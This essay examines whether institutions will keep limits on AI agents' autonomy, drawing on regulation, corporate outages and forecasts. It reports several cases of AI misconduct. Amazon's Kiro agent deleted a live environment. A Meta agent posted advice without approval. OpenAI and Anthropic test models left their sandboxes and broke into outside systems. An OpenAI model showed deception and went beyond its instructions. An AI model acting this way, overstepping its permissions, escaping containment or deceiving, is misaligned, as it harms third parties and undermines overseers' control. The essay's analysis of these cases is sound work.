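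A software update can also bring a product under financial regulation. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that technology companies' products could come within the FCA's remit as they gain the ability to arrange borrowing, make payments or invest. Suppose an assistant compares loans for its users, and its developer believes this needs no authorization. If the next version also applies for the loans, the developer may unintentionally have become an unauthorized credit broker. The FCA plans to keep reviewing agentic products as they change, which will require it to find out about the changes.

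The FCA itself called for tougher AI rules in July as agents spread in banking, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that it made the case in a review published after members of Parliament criticised regulators. A regulator has an interest in gaining wider powers, but it is also well placed to know the limits of its existing powers.

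Binding rules take longer to write than guidance does. The FSB took four months to move from its draft to its final text, which dropped the comparison with employees. California's consultations on its driverless vehicle rules ran from April 2025 to February 2026. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its human oversight duty will not apply until more than three years later. By comparison, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code nearly doubled in about three months, according to Anthropic's usage data.

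This delay is less of a problem for permits than for detailed rules. California's regulators did not have to predict that cars would drive into construction closures, because the regulations allow the department to act against any "imminent hazard", a phrase broad enough to cover failures that nobody foresaw. Regulators can also update guidance as new kinds of agent appear, but a firm that disagrees with the guidance may be free to ignore it.

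## When do institutions grant too much themselves?

Regulators mostly let companies decide how much freedom to give their own agents, which works only if companies judge this well. Companies that restrict outside agents are not always as strict with their own. Amazon went to court to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out of its store, and a Meta executive threatened to fire staff who ran OpenClaw on their regular work laptops. Yet both companies have had serious incidents involving AI tools their own engineers were using.

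### Amazon's 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let its Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

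Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. In Amazon's view, any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would for a change like this. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

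These accounts are compatible. If an engineer has too much access, so does an agent that works with the engineer's permissions, and giving an agent too much access by mistake is still over-delegation. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which supports the report of a missing approval. The company would have had little reason to do this if a second person already had to approve every such change.

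Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. A person with the same access could also have deleted the environment. But most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to fix it, so a permission tolerable for them may be too broad for an agent.

The damage was small, partly because AWS runs its regions separately. This limited how far a mistake could spread, even though Amazon had failed to limit what the agent could do. PocketOS had no such protection and lost its database and the backups stored with it in a single request.

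The Financial Times described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, and quoted a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later said the claim that it had affected AWS at all was "entirely false". The evidence for the second outage is much weaker than for the December outage, whose basic facts Amazon accepts.

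### Bad advice at Meta and Amazon

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without approval, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). An employee followed its advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, employees could see company and user data they were not authorized to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

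The Information, which broke the story, had seen an internal incident report. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The agent's advice was probably not the only cause, since Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) mentions that other security issues reportedly contributed.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton pointed out that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. Clayton said the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". That is true, but it means Meta's protection depended on one employee being alert.

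The agent ran in what Clayton called a "secure development environment", which may have limited the changes it could make directly. But the environment could not stop an employee with more access from making the change on the agent's advice. Read-only access has the same weakness, because an agent can still persuade someone with write access to make a change.

Something similar happened at Amazon's retail business. Amazon says that one of its recent outages involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers could not check out. Amazon says that only one of the incidents, which it does not identify, involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them.

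An internal Amazon document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before staff met to discuss the incidents. The deletion is hard to interpret, because an employee might remove a claim for being wrong or for being embarrassing. A note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, is better evidence. He told staff that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI, and that it would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the store. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But if Treadwell's note is accurate, engineers were using the tools before the company had settled how to use them safely.

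### When AI developers lost control of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models, while being tested on cybersecurity skills, had left the test environments and entered the systems of organizations that had not chosen to take part. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's reached three organizations that the company did not name.

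Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Neither company noticed. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found it in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything either.

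Anthropic ran the tests without the monitoring and filters it uses on released models, to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, and that checking the connections beforehand could have revealed the problem. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, made a similar mistake when he stored a token without knowing it could delete data. Anthropic misjudged what an agent could reach despite being a far larger organization with expertise in AI safety.

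OpenAI had more warning before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's technical report on the incident. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by unintended means, which can teach them to do it again.

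Of the recent institutional cases, this one comes closest to an institution knowingly delegating too much. But warning signs look clearer in hindsight, and the on-call staff may not have known what the other team had seen. A single user who sees an agent misbehave twice knows about both incidents, while in a company two people may each know about only one.

*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. By late August, Meta had also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Three developers are still a small sample, but they include companies that decide which settings and safeguards other people's agents have.

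Both companies also acted once they understood the problem. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI paused some of its work on models.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies to questions it sent in October. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act.

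It may not be able to do so here, because the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law covers this. If it does not, the Commission would have little power over tests in which developers run their newest models without the usual safeguards.

### Robodebt

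Institutions were delegating too much to machines before AI agents existed. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Previously, when someone's tax records did not match the income they had reported to the welfare agency, an officer would usually investigate and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the difference, sometimes with evidence from jobs held years before. If they did not provide it, the system estimated their income by averaging.

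Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight (two weeks). The system took income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the period of employment they showed, often a full year. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and receives benefits for the other half while truthfully reporting no income. If the system spreads their $26,000 over 26 fortnights, they appear to have earned $1,000 in every one. It then records $13,000 of undeclared earnings while they were on benefits, and issues a demand to repay money they were entitled to.

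Under Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

The commission also traced what happened to the warnings. In 2014 government lawyers advised that the law did not allow officials' planned use of averaging. The next year's cabinet proposal nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was necessary. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averaging. The government kept using the method on other people and did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised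 against averaging, but officials left the advice in draft. The government stopped using the method only in late 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court.

The warnings failed largely because the people who received them had reasons not to act. The government had promised large savings from the scheme, and officials were reluctant to tell ministers that it was unlawful. The commission found that officials had also misled the ombudsman, who was supposed to check the scheme independently.

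Robodebt applied a fixed formula and chose no steps of its own, so it was not an AI agent. It treated identical records identically and would have scored perfectly on a consistency measure like the one Rabanser and colleagues propose. Anyone could have found its main flaw in advance by checking the formula by hand against one casual worker's payslips, whereas an agent's flaws may appear only after thousands of tasks.

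It is therefore poor evidence about how AI agents fail, but it does show how institutions can fail. The government had its own lawyers, an appeals tribunal and an ombudsman, yet it removed a human check to save money and carried on for years after people had explained what was wrong.

### How an employee's choice becomes the company's

Senior officials chose to adopt Robodebt, but a company can also over-delegate without any senior person deciding to, for example when staff use AI that the company has not approved. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries with KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on managing AI. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI. The survey covered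 AI tools in general, most of which could not delete a database, so it does not show how many employees run unapproved agents today. It does suggest that many would do so even if a policy forbade it.

If each of a company's 200 employees has an independent 1% chance of running an unapproved agent on a work computer, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Requiring several people to approve a deployment makes a company more cautious than its typical employee, but this protection disappears if any one employee can start an agent alone, because the company is then exposed to the choices of its least cautious employees.

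Agents can also inherit an employee's access, as Kiro did. A company gives an engineer broad permissions because it trusts that person's judgment, and may expect the engineer to use the most dangerous ones only in an emergency. When the engineer starts an agent, the agent may receive all those permissions without anyone asking whether it is reliable enough to have them. If the agent then makes a change, the company's records may show only that an authorized engineer made it.

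Third, institutions can grant too much when reviewers approve work out of habit. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said people were so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but it fits the experiments on approval fatigue. Errors are also harder for careful reviewers to catch when the code looks right. David Loker, an executive at the code review company CodeRabbit, described AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. It might have passed a quick review, and it would have crashed the company's live database.

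Proper review also uses up some of the time AI saves. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. Nolan attributes the difference partly to junior developers not yet seeing the faults. If so, a company that moves work from senior to junior staff because AI has made the work easier may record a larger saving while missing more errors.

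Managers may have reasons to accept this. Loker told Nolan that it is "very easy to measure throughput increase" but hard to trace what happens afterwards. A manager whose team ships twice as many features can report the gain this quarter, while the faults may surface a year later in another team's system. Amazon had set a goal of 80% weekly use of its AI coding tool and was tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A target like this encourages engineers to use the tool even when it doesn't suit the task. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The published accounts don't connect the cuts to the outages, but a company with fewer staff and more AI-assisted changes has less time to review each change.

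### When does an individual case carry over?

These routes help to identify when a story about one careless user is evidence about an institution. It is informative to the extent that three conditions hold:

- The incentives are the same. The employee, like the user in the story, saves time by letting the agent act alone. If the employee would lose less than the user did when something went wrong, the story may even understate the risk.
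- The interface is the same. The employee works with a similar agent, with similar permissions, default settings and approval prompts.
- There is no independent check. Nobody else has to agree before the employee's choice takes effect, and no technical limit would block a bad action.

Alexey Grigorev's accident meets these conditions unusually well. Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified the live system and destroyed it, including a database with years of course data. AWS helped him recover the data. He wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it carry out the changes from start to finish had removed safety checks.

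Much the same thing had happened at AWS itself in December. In both cases an engineer wanted a routine job done, a coding agent had the engineer's permissions on a live system, and no second person had to approve the deletion. Grigorev's story is therefore good evidence about companies whose engineers can work this way, but much weaker evidence about companies that require a second approval, as AWS now does.

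The last condition matters most, but a reviewer alone does not break the link between the individual and the institution. Suppose employees make a reckless choice in 50 of every 1,000 tasks.

| Check on the employee's choice | Reckless choices that take effect |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A reviewer who misses 10% | 5 |
| A reviewer who misses 86% | 43 |

The 86% is roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's hired testers approved. When a reviewer is that inattentive, the institution is almost as reckless as its employees, even though its policy requires two people to agree. An outsider who knows only the policy cannot tell which of the last two rows describes the institution.

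The loss of a private inbox is weak evidence about a bank's payment system, because the bank's system puts other people's money at risk and its agent may have its own limited credentials, a spending limit and a separate team that can stop it.

The bank can still be unsafe, because institutions can be reckless in ways that no individual case would reveal. Robodebt had no careless user with an agent. Its incentives came from a budget, it operated on a scale no individual could have reached, and officials kept it going by ignoring or misleading the people who were supposed to check it.

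## Will institutional limits hold in the deployments that matter most?

Banks, employers and regulators restrict AI agents today, but they may not keep these restrictions as agents improve. Some researchers expect institutions to change slowly however fast AI advances, while others expect competition to push them into giving up control. Some uses are also outside any institution's control, and one person with an openly available agent may be able to harm many others.

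### Institutions set the pace

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its largest effects will take decades. Applied to agents in consequential deployments, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, not when somebody develops it.
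2. In consequential work, deployment needs the agreement of organizations that answer to courts, regulators or professional bodies.
3. Those organizations change slowly, and a better model does not make them change much faster.
4. So agents' permitted autonomy in consequential work will grow slowly, even if their abilities grow fast.

Premise 3 is the boldest. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. However good an agent becomes, someone still has to let it prescribe drugs or move a bank's money.

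Narayanan and Kapoor use medicine as an example. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from carelessly handing over decisions. Most American doctors in one survey said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures are old and describe chatbots, not agents, but they show that widespread AI use in a high-risk profession can consist mostly of low-risk uses.

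Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay also discusses a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital records software company. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the tool's failure as a reason for caution in safety-critical work. But hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers measured its failures, so it is also an example of hospitals moving too fast.

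The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, rejects the whole approach. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make claims about what AI cannot do irrelevant. If this is right, forecasts about ability will fail. Permission may not arrive as quickly, because an agent does not acquire a license by becoming more intelligent. It would have to get around the institutions or be so useful that they gave in.

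Institutional limits can be bypassed, which is why the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic count against premise 1. The models that entered other organizations' systems were still in testing, so no customer, insurer or licensing body had yet had a chance to refuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor advise concentrating on deployment, but limits applied at deployment come too late to stop a model that can do damage from inside a poorly isolated test environment.

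### Judgment or inertia?

An institution can be slow because it is weighing evidence or because nobody has got round to changing anything. One way to tell is to check whether its limits change when the evidence does. California let Waymo expand in 2025, then barred its cars from freeways in 2026 after a specific, repeated failure, which suggests the state was weighing evidence. Air traffic control seems more like a case of inertia. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernize have become plain.

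Observers often disagree about which of the two they are looking at. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) considers self-driving cars safer than human drivers and cites resistance to them as a case of preserving the status quo for its own sake. *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, blames Congress for letting two bills on self-driving cars fail, and notes that more than 278,000 people died in American traffic between 2018 and 2024. It concedes that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths. It also relies on hindsight, because hardly any car had carried the public without a driver in 2017, and legislators did not have the safety record that supports the cars now.

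Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data yet to judge fatal crashes, and that Waymo will need about a billion miles. It had driven at least 200 million. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would cause 2.4 deaths over 200 million miles on average, and would have about a 9% chance of causing none. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths over that distance, it would be only moderate evidence that they are safer than human drivers. Over a billion miles, cars as dangerous as human drivers would cause about 12 deaths on average, so a record of no deaths would be very hard to explain by luck.

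Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is already much stronger. One official might approve the cars because they injure fewer people, while another waits for data on deaths. Both may be exercising judgment, but they disagree about how much evidence to demand.

Inertia can also restrain agents, but it restrains good and bad uses alike. It preserves whatever arrangement is already in place, so once a company has given a decision to an agent and the staff who used to make it have left, inertia tends to keep the decision with the agent.

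Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's impact to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on progress in AI, but they also want institutions to reform and loosen some limits. For example, they accept that clinical trials will delay new drugs however quickly AI discovers them, but ask how to make the trials faster. If such reforms succeed, institutions will slow AI less than they do now.

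### Competition erodes limits

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to lose control step by step, without any AI seizing power. Their argument about companies, with its less explicit premises filled in, is this:

1. As AI improves, companies that let it make decisions become faster and cheaper than companies that keep strict human oversight.
2. Customers and investors reward the faster, cheaper companies.
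3. No rule makes all the competitors keep the same oversight.
4. So cautious companies must loosen their limits or lose business.

Governments face similar pressure, because a country that relies on people for defense or regulation may fall behind one that relies on AI. This weakens the argument that regulators could supply the missing rule. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can turn economic power into political influence, as the tobacco industry did for decades, so a regulator may loosen its rules when companies most need restraining.

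Kulveit and colleagues worry that economies and states would have less reason to serve people once they no longer depended on people's work. This could happen even if every user were careful, each decision to hand over work were sensible, and the agent were completely reliable at its task. News stories about careless users are therefore almost irrelevant to their argument.

Premise 2 depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose companies that give agents little oversight grow by 15% a year and companies with strict oversight grow by 5%. If the permissive companies start with 10% of the market, they will have half of it in about 24 years, even if no strict company changes its rules. In practice, strict companies would probably copy them much sooner. But if agents' mistakes put one in ten permissive companies out of business every year, the permissive group grows by only 3.5% a year and loses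 market share. If customers and strangers bear the losses instead, the permissive companies survive and keep their advantage. Courts, insurers and counterparties can therefore change which kind of company gains market share.

Clear cases of an institution loosening a limit because a rival had done so are hard to find. Amazon's target of 80% weekly use of its coding tool shows pressure to use AI, but Amazon could have met it without giving the tool any more freedom. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The provision shows that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but it does not show that OpenAI has loosened its requirements in response.

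### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also provides the best recent evidence of restraint. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, and it now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release and released the model that month.

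On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

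Those two facts may be connected. Jain said, according to Beaumont's (2026) summary in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A persistent agent keeps trying to get past whatever blocks it, which is useful if the obstacle is a software bug and dangerous if it is a missing permission. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was persistent in this sense.

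OpenAI gave up a planned release in a fast-moving market, so competitive pressure does not always override caution. But it sacrificed less than readers of the headlines might think, because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other new models that same month. Caution may also have been good business, since customers do not want an agent that deceives them, and a second public incident soon after the one involving Hugging Face would have been expensive. OpenAI also made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety.

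A better test would be a profitable model that customers wanted and whose risks fell mainly on other people. OpenAI doubts that a company can keep up restraint alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back by itself can lose ground, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposes that all developers show that their safeguards work before crossing agreed thresholds. Shared rules would remove premise 3 of the argument from competition. They would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to want them. The proposal leaves open the exact thresholds and how to pass the first check.

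*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. OpenAI's pause was a short interruption caused by an accident. If worse accidents lead to longer pauses, cautious institutions will face less pressure from rivals with better agents.

### Uses that pass no gate

Both arguments so far are about institutions. Some uses of agents involve no institution that could refuse, and here individual willingness matters directly:

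1. One person can run an openly available agent without the agreement of an employer, bank, insurer or regulator.
2. Such an agent can do serious harm to many other people, or soon will be able to.
3. So the amount of harm depends partly on what individuals are willing to let their agents do.

Kapoor and colleagues, who have more faith in institutions than most, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they accept most of premise 1. They call society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defense.

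The famous accidents offer little support for premise 2. Summer Yue lost her own emails, and PocketOS's hosting company could have refused the deletion that hurt its customers. The campaign in which open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organizations harmed outsiders on a larger scale, but the attackers presumably intended the harm, and more caution among ordinary users would not prevent such attacks.

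OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests are better evidence, because their models entered strangers' systems without anyone intending it. Large companies ran these tests, but an individual running an equally capable open model could have the same accident, with less monitoring and no legal department. That person would also have less reason to be careful than someone risking only their own files, since other people would suffer most of the damage.

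Which institutional limits remain depends on where the model runs. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces.

| How the person runs the agent | Can the model's developer stop it? | Can a hosting firm stop it? | Can the target stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model on the developer's servers | Yes, by refusing requests or closing the account | Often the developer controls the hosting | Yes, if its security is good enough |
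| With an open model on rented servers | Not after release | Yes, if it notices or receives a complaint | Yes, if its security is good enough |
| With an open model on their own computer | Not after release | No | Yes, if its security is good enough |

An open-source agent can use a closed model. OpenClaw's code is public, but a user can connect it to a model that runs on a company's servers, and that company can cut the user off. Many people who seem to answer to nobody are therefore subject to at least one company's limits.

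Access to a hosted model can be tightly restricted. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer. Nobody could do this with a model that people had already downloaded. A developer can still make an open model safer, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training, but only before release.

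The last column applies in every row, so the security of potential victims matters more as the other gates disappear. Suppose a million people run capable open agents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 63%. That would fall to about 10% if everyone became ten times as careful, or if potential victims improved their security enough to stop nine out of ten such accidents.

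Individual caution therefore matters here, as the argument from recklessness assumes. But it is hard to make a million people ten times as careful, while one software company can fix a flaw for all its customers at once.

### A delay or a lasting limit?

People who support the same restriction today may disagree about whether it should end once agents have shown that they are reliable enough or stay in place even then.

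In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written for Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making. In a footnote, however, the *AI 2027* forecasters say it may make sense to hand important decisions to AIs once someone has rigorously shown that they are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, which suggests that humans would keep a role for longer.

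The two kinds of limit can look identical for years. In an invented example, the largest payment that agents can handle reliably doubles every year. Bank A allows agents to make payments up to the size they could handle reliably two years earlier. Bank B follows the same policy but never lets an agent pay more than $1,000 without approval.

| Year | Reliable up to | Bank A allows | Bank B allows |
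|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | $2,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 | $32,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |

Until the end of year 3, the banks allow their agents the same amounts. Bank A's limit is temporary, yet the gap between what its agents can do and what they are allowed to do grows from $3,000 in year 3 to $24,000 in year 6. A widening gap is therefore not evidence of a lasting limit, since it can also appear when agents improve quickly and institutions follow after a fixed delay.

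GPT-6.1 Astra shows the same ambiguity. Ray reported that OpenAI would not release the model, while Beaumont called the decision a delay. Both descriptions can be right. OpenAI may never release that version, but the decision delayed its next release in the series by weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* recorded.

A forecast that autonomy will grow slowly needs evidence of how long institutions take to extend an agent's permissions after it has met a stated standard, and whether that period is getting shorter. Researchers could measure both. The slow electrification of factories and the slow pace of clinical trials are relevant, but neither shows that autonomy will stop at a lower level, because factories did eventually electrify and regulators do eventually approve drugs.

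To forecast that agents will end up with less autonomy, we need evidence that institutions keep limits after agents have met the standard, and a reason for those limits that better performance would not remove. For example, people may want a human judge to sentence a defendant because they think a person should answer for the decision, even if an AI would make fewer mistakes. The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification already sets a limit that better accuracy would not lift. The law's wording shows what legislators intended, but they can amend it, so it doesn't show how long the limit will last.

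Competition threatens lasting limits more than temporary ones. Bank A loses some business by waiting two years, and under pressure from rivals it might wait only one. Bank B gives up more every year, because the agents it refuses keep getting better. By year 6, agents could reliably make payments up to 32 times Bank B's limit, and it is still turning those payments down. Anyone who predicts that Bank B will keep its limit has to explain why its managers, customers or regulators would keep accepting that growing loss.
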